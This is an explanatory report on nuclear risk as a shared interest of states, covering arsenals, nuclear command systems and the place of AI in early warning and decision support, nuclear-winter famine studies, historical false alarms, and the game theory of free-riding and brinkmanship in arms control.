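# Nuclear risk as a shared interest of all states, and the prospects for agreement on AI in nuclear weapons systems

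## What are nuclear risks, and where does AI enter nuclear command?

Nuclear risk combines the chance that a nuclear weapon will explode, in war or by mistake, with the harm that would follow. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Almost every government says it wants to avoid nuclear war, and in that sense a lower risk serves all of them. It is harder to tell whether each would gain enough from an agreement to accept its terms, such as limiting its own forces or letting a rival inspect them. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes both the shared interest and the prospects for agreement harder to assess, because armed forces have begun to bring it into the systems that warn of an attack and carry a leader's orders.

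### The nine arsenals

Governments keep most details of their arsenals secret, so the public figures are estimates. The figures below are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile consists of deployed warheads and stored warheads that a military could prepare for use. The total also includes retired warheads that await dismantling.

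| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel (undeclared) | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Some of these estimates are less certain than others. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads rests partly on what US officials said in private. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says only that North Korea has "possibly assembled" around 60 warheads, with material for at least 30 more. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), counting for the Federation of American Scientists, reach the same world total as SIPRI but put deployed warheads at 3,912. SIPRI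 gave that same deployed figure for January 2025, so the difference may come from when the counts were updated rather than from a real disagreement.

How fast a nuclear war could start depends on the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads kept on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of them are Russian or American, and a few are French or British. China and India may occasionally put a handful on alert. SIPRI counts every Pakistani, Israeli and North Korean warhead as stored, meaning it would need some preparation before use.

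### Deterrence and launch on warning

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure that retaliation would do unacceptable harm to any attacker. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from a US think tank, defines it in roughly this way. The threat of retaliation works only if a potential attacker believes it, so a state wants a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States usually rely on submarines for this because an enemy can't easily find them. Missiles in fixed silos are easier to destroy.

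Launch on warning is one answer to the weakness of silos. The state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. This saves the missiles, but the decision to launch rests on sensor data alone. A state can instead ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The United States deliberately leaves open which it would do. Its plans contain elements of launching on warning, riding out an attack, and launching after the first detonations, according to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

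China may be moving the same way. Kristensen and Korda report that, according to the US Department of Defense, China is building an "early warning counterstrike" posture. China also continues to promise that it will never use nuclear weapons first. The posture and the promise are compatible in theory, because a state that launches on warning believes the other side has already fired, but if the warning is false, that state will have fired first without meaning to.

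### Four routes to nuclear use

Deliberate use is the simplest case, in which a leader who understands the situation decides to fire, either first or in reply. In accidental use, a fire, a crash or a mechanical fault sets off a weapon without anyone deciding to fire it. In ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, recalled a near miss in which a Titan II missile blew up in its silo and threw its warhead out. US designers have since moved away from liquid-fuelled missiles and sensitive explosives.

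Unauthorised use is a launch by someone without the legal power to order one, such as a rogue crew or an intruder. Inadvertent use results from a crisis that neither side meant to take that far. A leader might mistake a false alarm for an attack (there were several false alarms during the Cold War), or a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. According to SIPRI, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles in May 2025. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, but a state could see a strike on such a base as an attempt to disarm it.

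The boundary between deliberate and inadvertent use is blurry, since somebody gives the order in both, but the distinction matters because the safeguards differ. US forces follow what officers call the "always/never" rule: weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. Locks, codes and two-person procedures serve the "never" half by guarding against accidents and rogue crews. They offer little protection if a president believes a false warning, because the order is then genuine and the crew has every reason to obey it. Much of the worry about AI concerns this case, because software can shape what the leader believes.

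### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, inform leaders, and carry or withhold an order to use nuclear weapons. The US system has about 250 separate parts, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The United States publishes far more about its system than the other eight nuclear-armed states do about theirs, so it is the best example to use.

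Computers have been in this chain since the 1950s. Hays starts with SAGE, an air defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. Later radars used automatic signal processing to filter out clutter, and from the 1970s satellites detected missile plumes by their infrared signature. Much of this older automation applies rules that engineers wrote in advance, whereas machine-learning systems derive their rules from large numbers of examples. Even the developers of these systems often can't explain a particular answer. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems trained on text to produce text.

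People use "AI" for all of these, which causes some confusion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* says that AI has been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, and treats the newer models as a separate matter. Someone who reserves the term for machine learning could say that the same radar contains no AI.

**Detection.** An intercontinental ballistic missile can reach the United States from Russia in under 30 minutes. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland then track it in mid-flight. The US Department of Defense says Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes.

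Older automation is used mainly in missile warning, and machine learning seems likely to arrive there early. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that separates missile tracks from clutter, and other work explores how to tell real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, AI is likely to take a larger role first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. AI may already be in some Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, according to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI survey. The survey's evidence for particular systems comes largely from technical journals, the press and industry, so it indicates where AI is likely to be in use rather than confirming that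 it is.

**Warning.** Staff at warning and command centres must next decide whether the signal is real. In the US, they look for confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, normally an infrared satellite and a radar, so that a single fault can't lead them to confirm an attack that isn't happening. Officers then hold a series of conferences by secure link. They first review the warning data, then bring in the president if the evidence of an attack grows stronger.

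Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at minutes for some submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles. The conferences, the leader's decision, the message and the launch must all happen within that time. If the alert takes four minutes of a 30-minute flight, at most 26 remain for everything else. US war plans are secret, and no official public timetable divides those minutes between the leader and the crews.

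The main proposal at this step is data fusion, in which machine learning combines reports from many sensors into one picture. Vaddi argues that a faster and perhaps more accurate picture would give the president a few more minutes. A practical obstacle is that today's warning satellites are formally certified for nuclear use, while the larger fleets of cheaper satellites now being launched may feed the system without that certification. Hays asks how much weight officers should give such data, and how anyone could certify the software that merges it.

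**Decision.** In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president carries a card with codes that prove his or her identity. The president can pick from prepared options or ask for one that planners have adapted to the crisis. The decision has to be made quickly when the president is considering launch on warning. In other situations, a leader may have days or weeks to deliberate, as Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

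Most uses of AI at this step are only proposals. Software could simulate how an adversary would react, or recommend dropping targets that other weapons have already destroyed. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has begun to explore AI that its former commander said would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays notes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

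Language models are closer to nuclear command than that might suggest. US agencies have been piloting them for general work, and Shanahan worries that their output could end up in the intelligence a president sees without anyone in the room knowing.

**Order.** If the president decides to fire, the command centre in the Pentagon turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code. The centre sends it by several routes at once, including satellite and very low frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines.

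The military plans to replace its nuclear communications satellites by the 2030s, and has designed the new ones so that it can add machine learning later. A Pentagon research agency is also developing autonomous software agents that defend networks against cyberattack. A more ambitious proposal would let AI reroute messages around jamming faster than operators can. Hays rates this as a medium risk because it might bypass someone who should be part of the decision.

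Before a launch, the crew checks the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Electronic locks on most US weapons block arming without a valid code. Their designers wanted them to slow the process down, which fits poorly with software sold on its speed. Unlike a bomber, a missile can't be recalled after launch. AI that verifies orders or spots anomalies is still a proposal at this stage, and existing uses are mostly in maintenance and training.

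### How much AI is already there?

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. A few months later, Kristensen and Korda wrote in a SIPRI chapter that AI and machine learning clearly contribute to the development and operation of many NC3 systems, but mainly in support tasks such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. The two accounts are compatible if "directly" covers only warning and decision. But Kristensen and Korda write that this limited role "is assumed", and because of the secrecy around these systems, outsiders have little evidence to test that assumption.

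Other states' nuclear chains of command differ from the American one. In a nuclear campaign, Chinese orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units, according to a US-commissioned study that Saalman cites. Russia inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to get a launch order through even if an attack had killed the leadership. A state that keeps its warheads in storage has less use for software that saves two minutes, at least until it changes its posture. The nine nuclear-armed states would therefore enter any talks about AI in nuclear command under quite different time pressures.

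### In, on and out of the loop

Most nuclear-armed states have made some promise of human control, commonly described as keeping a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the US Department of Defense's definition, under which a person is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A US nuclear missile launch is an example, since it requires an order from the president and action by a crew. A person is on the loop if the weapon can act without their approval but they can stop it. For example, a warship's close-in gun on its automatic setting fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes.

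When a person is "out of the loop", the machine completes an action without anyone having the chance to approve or stop it. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi gave a hypothetical nuclear example in which a president approves "option 1A" and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike their targets without further approval. No US nuclear delivery system works like that today. The president in this example is in the loop for the decision to start but out of it for each strike. "Out of the loop" therefore means little unless people specify which action it covers, and states have no agreed definition of it.

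### Risk reduction, arms control and disarmament

Risk reduction makes nuclear use less likely and does not require cutting warheads. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. Arms control sets agreed limits on weapons or on how states deploy and use them. New START, for example, capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces until the treaty expired in February 2026. Disarmament means reducing arsenals to zero.

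The world's total number of nuclear warheads fell by 54 during 2025, on SIPRI's estimates, but this did not make nuclear war less likely. The total fell because Russia and the United States dismantled retired warheads. Over the same year, the usable stockpile grew by 131 warheads and the number deployed grew by 100, partly through new deployments and partly because SIPRI revised its estimates.

A promise to keep a person in charge of launch decisions is a risk reduction measure. If states turned that promise into an agreed limit on what software may do in nuclear command, it would be arms control, and each state would want a way to check that the others were complying.

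## Why is lower nuclear risk said to benefit every state?

People who describe lower nuclear risk as a common interest usually rely on an argument with four steps:

1. A nuclear war would harm states that took no part in it.
2. Some of the danger comes from error, and a war that began by mistake would serve no government's policy.
3. Measures exist that make such errors less likely, or easier to catch in time.
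4. Every state therefore has an interest in those measures.

Advocates often claim more than these four steps do. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told a meeting of Nobel laureates that "more nuclear weapons will not make anyone, anywhere, safer", in a speech the association published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The four steps don't support this claim, because they concern mistakes, not the number of weapons a state needs to deter an attack.

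### Smoke, harvests and famine

The blast, burns and nearby fallout from a nuclear war would mainly harm the countries fighting it and their neighbours. Most of the worldwide harm that scientists predict would come from smoke. Nuclear weapons set cities on fire, and in some conditions the fires merge into a single firestorm, which draws in air from every side and drives hot smoke upwards. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, dimming sunlight and cooling the ground. Scientists have called the extreme form of this cooling "nuclear winter" since the 1980s.

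Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led the best-known study of the famine that could follow, published in 2022. Her team put six amounts of soot into a climate model, fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries, and worked out how many calories each country would have left in the second year after the war. The first five rows below describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war of the United States and its allies against Russia, in which weapons also hit China. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

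| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

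In the smallest war modelled, the world's crops would yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a larger fall than any since UN records began in 1961. The loss would reach 50% if a war produced 47 million tonnes of soot, and about 90% if it produced 150 million.

The famine figures also depend on assumptions about how people would behave. Xia's team assumed that all international trade in food stops, that people use up their stores in the first year, and that they then eat half of the grain now fed to animals. In the model, each country feeds as many people as it can, and everyone else gets nothing. The team left out some factors that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and others that would ease it, such as greenhouses and hardier crops. In Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, Xia acknowledged that the study makes many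 assumptions and simplifications about the food system.

For the smallest war, the assumption that food trade ends affects the result more than the soot does. Ending food trade without a war would leave about 5% of people without enough food, by the team's figures. That is roughly 350 million people on the study's 2010 population, more than the 255 million for the smallest war in the top row. (The war figure is probably lower because people also eat animal feed in that scenario.) If countries shared food equally, there would be enough for everyone after the smallest war, but not after the largest.

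Some of the scenarios also involve more weapons than the countries have. SIPRI estimates that India and Pakistan have 360 warheads between them, so they could not fight a 500-weapon war today, and a 250-weapon war would use about 70% of their combined stockpile. Neither country has tested a weapon larger than about 45 kilotons. The US-Russian scenario involves 4,400 weapons, more than the 4,012 that SIPRI counts as deployed worldwide, though both countries have more in storage.

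The middle scenarios matter most for the argument about shared interests, because several nuclear-armed states are bystanders in them. If a war in South Asia produced 27 million tonnes of soot and farmers kept feeding their animals as they do now, the food available would fall by 64% in China, 83% in Russia and 62% in the United States. The modelled climate-related loss in India is only 2%, because the cooling is strongest in the north, though India would suffer terribly from the bombs themselves. If these results are even roughly right, Russia and China have a strong reason to care how carefully India and Pakistan handle their weapons.

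### The dispute over how high the soot would rise

Researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, think this picture is wrong for a small war. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) modelled the war in the top row of the table, with each side using fifty 15-kiloton weapons. It simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire, whereas earlier studies had estimated how much soot the fires would send up. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. The effects on global temperature were small, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

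The same team also tried placing 5 million tonnes of soot directly at 9 to 13 kilometres, and the climate responded much as it had in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high up, but disagree about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups' work, likewise attributes the difference to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

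Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and other critics replied that the fires in the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind. They also said the simulation was too short and left out the heat released when water condenses in smoke to form cloud, which could lift the soot higher. In their 2019 *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos researchers reported new runs with a range of fuel loads and defended their wind speed and the length of the simulation. They agreed that the effect of cloud heating needs more research and that their model had not produced a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because so many of the buildings are concrete.

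A third study suggests that both groups could be right about different targets. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) modelled the same hundred-weapon war, using separate models for the smoke plumes and the climate. According to ZME Science, it found that the world would cool by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, and by little or nothing if the fires were in suburbs. Reisner has told Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, that the effect of a nuclear war on the climate is still unresolved.

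The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not choose between the two groups. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its terms of reference excluded radioactive fallout. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and is especially large for the fires and human behaviour. It also thought some earlier scenarios were too extreme because they assumed that a state would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Its own scenarios involve 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 detonations. The committee mainly recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

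The United Nations is conducting a separate assessment of the effects of nuclear war. The General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel in December 2024, and UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries voted for it. China voted in favour, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel's 21 experts will cover the climate, radiation, farming, health and the economy, and will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The UN last made a study this broad in 1988. The panel was still working when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) came out in November.

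Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair of the panel and a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, has already given his own view. He told reporters that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. Even Xia's largest estimate falls short of human extinction.

### Trade, money and refugees

Economic harm from a nuclear strike could spread to other countries even without a firestorm. In *Global Nuclear Effects*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) point out that about 70% of international trade involves supply chains that cross several countries. Many of the cities with the largest stock exchanges and data centres, such as New York, London and Beijing, are in nuclear-armed states. A single ship disrupted trade around the world when it blocked the Suez Canal, so the loss of one of these cities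 would probably disrupt it far more.

Economists have hardly modelled how a nuclear war would affect countries outside it, so the size of those effects is a guess. They published more than 30 studies of nuclear war and the economy between the 1950s and the 1980s, but much of that work was about how quickly the United States would recover from an attack on itself. Two economists, Dresch and Baum, calculated in 1973 that US output could return to 80% of its old level within nine years of a huge attack. In 1987 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that a much smaller attack, with 240 weapons aimed at the energy industry, could cripple the country for decades, because transport and food supplies also fail when fuel runs out. Most of the optimistic studies had assumed that property law, markets and government would keep working.

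Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues in NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) that even a "limited" nuclear war could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from the explosions. His argument is plausible, but it rests on how closely these systems depend on one another, and nobody has reliably estimated the damage. Estimates of refugee movements are also unreliable. The National Academies expect mass displacement that would strain shelter and supplies, and Xia's team expects people to head for Australia and New Zealand, where harvests would hold up best.

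The claim that bystanders would suffer seems safe for a war between the United States and Russia, even if the famine figures are several times too high. For a war with a hundred small weapons, the claim depends on an unsettled scientific dispute about fires and on economic effects that researchers have barely studied. Even without billions of deaths, a severe recession would give a distant state some interest in preventing the war. But how much the state would give up for safety depends heavily on how large that interest is.

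### Three false alarms and a stray missile

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

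The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, at a time of high tension. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a command centre outside Moscow, saw a warning that the United States had launched five missiles. The system gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Procedure required him to report an attack at once, but he judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov later said an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him, and that he did not fully trust the new satellites.

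Nazir and Imtiaz write that a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had passed the warning on. This is probably too strong. His superiors would still have had to believe him, the Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch, and Soviet ground radars would have shown no incoming missiles.

In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from a US submarine, and the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase he would have used to authorise a launch. The rocket came down in the Arctic, far from Russian territory. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Some specialists doubt that Russia came anywhere near firing.

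In March 2022, Indian air force personnel mistakenly fired a real but unarmed cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan a few minutes later. Nobody died. India took two days to admit the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. After an inquiry, it dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure. The missile was conventional, but Pakistan's commanders had to decide what it was while it was in the air.

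None of these episodes helped any government. Leaders sometimes raise the risk of war on purpose to make a rival back down, but nobody planned the false alarm in Colorado or the stray missile in Punjab. Error is especially important to the argument because even a state that wants its threats to frighten rivals can want its radars to be accurate.

### Did the safeguards work?

However, all four episodes ended without a war, and someone could reasonably take them as evidence that the system catches its mistakes and that the danger is smaller than it sounds. In 1979, officers checked a second source, as their procedures required, and the check worked. In 1995, the Russians tracked the rocket until they could see it was harmless.

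This account fits 1979 well. It fits 1983 less well, since Petrov stopped the error from going further by departing from his instructions, and another officer might have followed them. In 1995, a safeguard had already failed when the Norwegian notice went astray. In 2022, the safeguards against an unintended launch failed completely, and nothing worse happened because the warhead was empty, the missile landed in a field and Islamabad responded calmly. The timing was also fortunate in most of these cases. A false alarm is easiest to dismiss when nobody expects an attack, and only the 1983 incident came at a time of acute tension between the two sides.

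The decades without a nuclear war are compatible with a yearly risk of almost zero, but also with one of nearly 4%. The world has had at least two nuclear-armed states for 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3.8% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 0.962 to the power of 77, or about 5%. That would be lucky but not astonishing, so the peaceful years rule out only the highest figures.

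### How small yearly risks add up

Nobody knows the true yearly risk of nuclear war, so the following calculation is only an illustration. If the risk is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |

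A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war gives a 39% chance of at least one nuclear war over 50 years. Halving the yearly risk lowers that chance to 22%. A government focused on the next election might ignore a 1% risk because it sounds small, and nobody would notice the reduction in an ordinary year.

As the last column shows, the total risk keeps climbing as long as the yearly risk stays above zero. This is one reason supporters of disarmament say that only eliminating the weapons is enough. Risk reduction can still allow time for other changes. Real risk also varies from year to year. A few weeks of crisis may be more dangerous than a quiet decade, so a measure that works only in a crisis could matter more than its rare use would suggest.

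### Measures that would have helped

Several of the faults behind these incidents had simple remedies. After 1979, the United States built a separate centre for tests and exercises so that staff would no longer run them on the live warning system. Norway's notice would have prevented the Russian alarm in 1995 if someone had passed it to the radar crew. In 2022, India could have telephoned Pakistan immediately to say that the missile launch was an accident.

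It is hard to show how much such steps reduce the yearly risk, since the war they are meant to prevent has never happened. The evidence for them is indirect and comes from identifying the fault in a past incident and showing how a given step would have blocked it. This works better for old faults than for new ones. In June 1980, seven months after the training data caused its false alarm, US warning screens showed another attack that wasn't happening, this time because of a faulty computer chip, which a separate test centre could not have prevented.

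Safety measures can also have military drawbacks. If crews must wait for more evidence before they confirm an attack, they are less likely to act on a false alarm, but they lose time if the attack is real. That delay matters most to a state that relies on missiles in silos.

It is reasonable to think that some measures would lower the risk of error, though nobody can say by how much. An accidental war would harm most states and help none, so every state has at least some interest in seeing those measures adopted, though not necessarily in adopting them itself.

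### Why safety invites free-riding

Economists call something a "public good" if its provider cannot keep others from enjoying it and it does not run out as more people enjoy it. A lower risk of nuclear war fits this definition well. If Russia improves its warning radars, Americans and Chileans are both safer. Russia can't withhold that safety from people who don't pay for it, and the Chileans' safety takes nothing away from the Americans.

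Even if lower nuclear risk benefits every state, each would like the others to bear the burden of reducing it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a state loses 4 units by adopting a safety measure, and that each adoption gives all nine nuclear-armed states, including the adopter, a benefit of 1 unit. If all nine adopt the measure, each gains 9 and loses 4, for a net gain of 5. But a state that free-rides, staying out while the other eight adopt it, gains 8 and loses nothing. A state that adopts it alone loses 4 and gains 1. Whatever the others do, each state does better by staying out, and if they all reason this way, none adopts a measure that would have helped them all.

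The example understates how much a state can gain from making its own weapons safer. A nuclear weapon that explodes by accident will usually kill its owner's citizens first, so the owner gets a large share of the benefit from preventing it. The United States adopted its electronic locks and two-person procedures without waiting for a treaty. In the example, a state that received 5 units itself from a measure costing 4 would adopt it whatever the others did. Free-riding is a bigger problem when most of the benefit goes to foreigners, or when a measure would require a state to give up some advantage over its rival.

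A few careful states cannot make up for a careless one. Suppose that eight of the nine nuclear-armed states each add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of accidental war and that the ninth adds 0.6, for a total of 1%. The total falls to 0.8% if all eight careful states halve their share, but to 0.7% if only the careless state does. The state whose cooperation matters most may also feel least able to cooperate, perhaps because it is poor or because it fears that an enemy could destroy its weapons on the ground.

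### Two different claims

People who say that lower nuclear risk benefits everyone may mean that every state gains if the risk falls, or that every state gains enough to outweigh what it would give up under an agreement.

A state can gain from lower nuclear risk but still lose overall from the agreement that lowers it. Let *L* be the harm that a nuclear war would do to a particular state, *d* the amount by which an agreement would cut the yearly chance of war, and *c* what the state would give up each year under the agreement, in money, secrecy or military advantage. The state's yearly gain from the lower risk is *d* × *L*. Every state gains from lower risk if *d* × *L* is greater than zero for each of them, but *d* × *L* must be greater than *c* for each of them if every state is to gain overall.

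A state that would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war would gain an expected 5 units a year from an agreement that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. It should sign if doing so means giving up 3 units a year, and refuse if it means giving up 8, although it sincerely wants the risk to fall in both cases. Both the loss from war and the sacrifice the agreement requires vary a great deal between states. A country without nuclear weapons has no secrets about them to reveal, so it may give up almost nothing by signing. A nuclear-armed state may have to open its command system to a rival. States that gain a lot could in principle compensate those that would lose, but they would first have to agree on what each side's losses are worth.

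The four-step argument shows only that every state gains if the risk falls. It does not address *c*, and diplomats can accept every step without agreeing to anything burdensome.

Something like this happened in 2026, when members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) met for their five-yearly review. Under the treaty, most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how the draft agreement changed over four weeks. The final version kept the principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It also included more than the first draft on crisis communications, contacts between armed forces, and voluntary steps against miscalculation.

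Most of what the negotiators removed or weakened would have required the nuclear-armed states to give something up. The early draft had mentioned promises not to use nuclear weapons first, a successor to New START, and a halt to the production of material for bombs. The negotiators also dropped a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons. The conference works by consensus, so a single government's objection can be enough to remove a phrase, and at least one government may have thought that even this reference would require it to give something up. The United States said it would have accepted the milder text, but the conference still ended without agreement, mainly because of a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

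## If all would gain, why do states still run nuclear risks?

Free-riding partly explains why governments endorse safety in general but resist particular measures. Some governments also find the danger of nuclear war useful, because it can make a stronger enemy cautious or push a rival into giving way. A state that relies on this danger loses something when the danger falls. That loss is part of *c*, what a state gives up under an agreement, and it can be larger than the gain from a lower risk of war.

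### A threat that leaves something to chance

If two states can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, neither can fire without risking its own destruction. A threat to fire over anything less than national survival therefore looks like a bluff. French President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, offered a way round this problem, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state can take steps that make war more likely to start without anyone choosing it, rather than threatening to start one on purpose. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat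 to jump. But if one moves closer to the edge, the chance of a fatal slip rises for both, and the other may give in to end the danger.

In a crisis, a state can raise the risk of war by putting its missiles on higher alert or letting field commanders decide when to fire. Suppose two rivals, A and B, would each lose 1,000 units in a war. If it backed down in their dispute, A would lose 20 units and B would lose 10. A does better to stand firm as long as the chance of war is below 2%, and B as long as it is below 1%. If A raises the risk to 1.5%, B should back down, and there will probably be no war. But if they go through ten crises, each with a 1.5% risk of war, the chance of at least one war is 14%.

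When state A tries to pressure state B in a crisis, its leverage depends on a danger that grows while B holds out and stops when B gives in. A radar that mistakes a research rocket for a missile in peacetime gives A no leverage, so A can help prevent such errors without giving up much. An agreement to keep missiles off alert during a crisis would require A to give up much more, because it would remove the danger A uses to pressure B.

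Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats achieve anything beyond deterring an attack on one's own country. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the dispute. The sceptics Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons help with anything beyond self-defence. Matthew Kroenig argues that they can be effective tools of coercion. If the sceptics are right, states that practise brinkmanship run large risks for very little benefit. But a government that believes its threats work will want to keep them, even if it is mistaken.

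### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described a side effect of nuclear deterrence, now known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, a smaller war looks safer to start, so stability at the nuclear level can make such wars more likely.

The usual example is the Kargil War of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the change. India fought back, and Pakistan withdrew. Schwartz and Horowitz call it the only direct conflict between nuclear-armed powers that meets a standard academic threshold for war. Sceptics count it as a failure of nuclear blackmail. It also fits the paradox. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, but India kept its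 aircraft on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, which suggests that the nuclear danger still had some effect.

The paradox depends on confidence that a war will stay conventional, but a state with weaker conventional forces wants its enemy to doubt this. During the Cold War, NATO expected to be outnumbered on the ground in Europe, so it threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. If Soviet leaders had been sure that no war in Germany could turn nuclear, NATO would have needed far larger armies.

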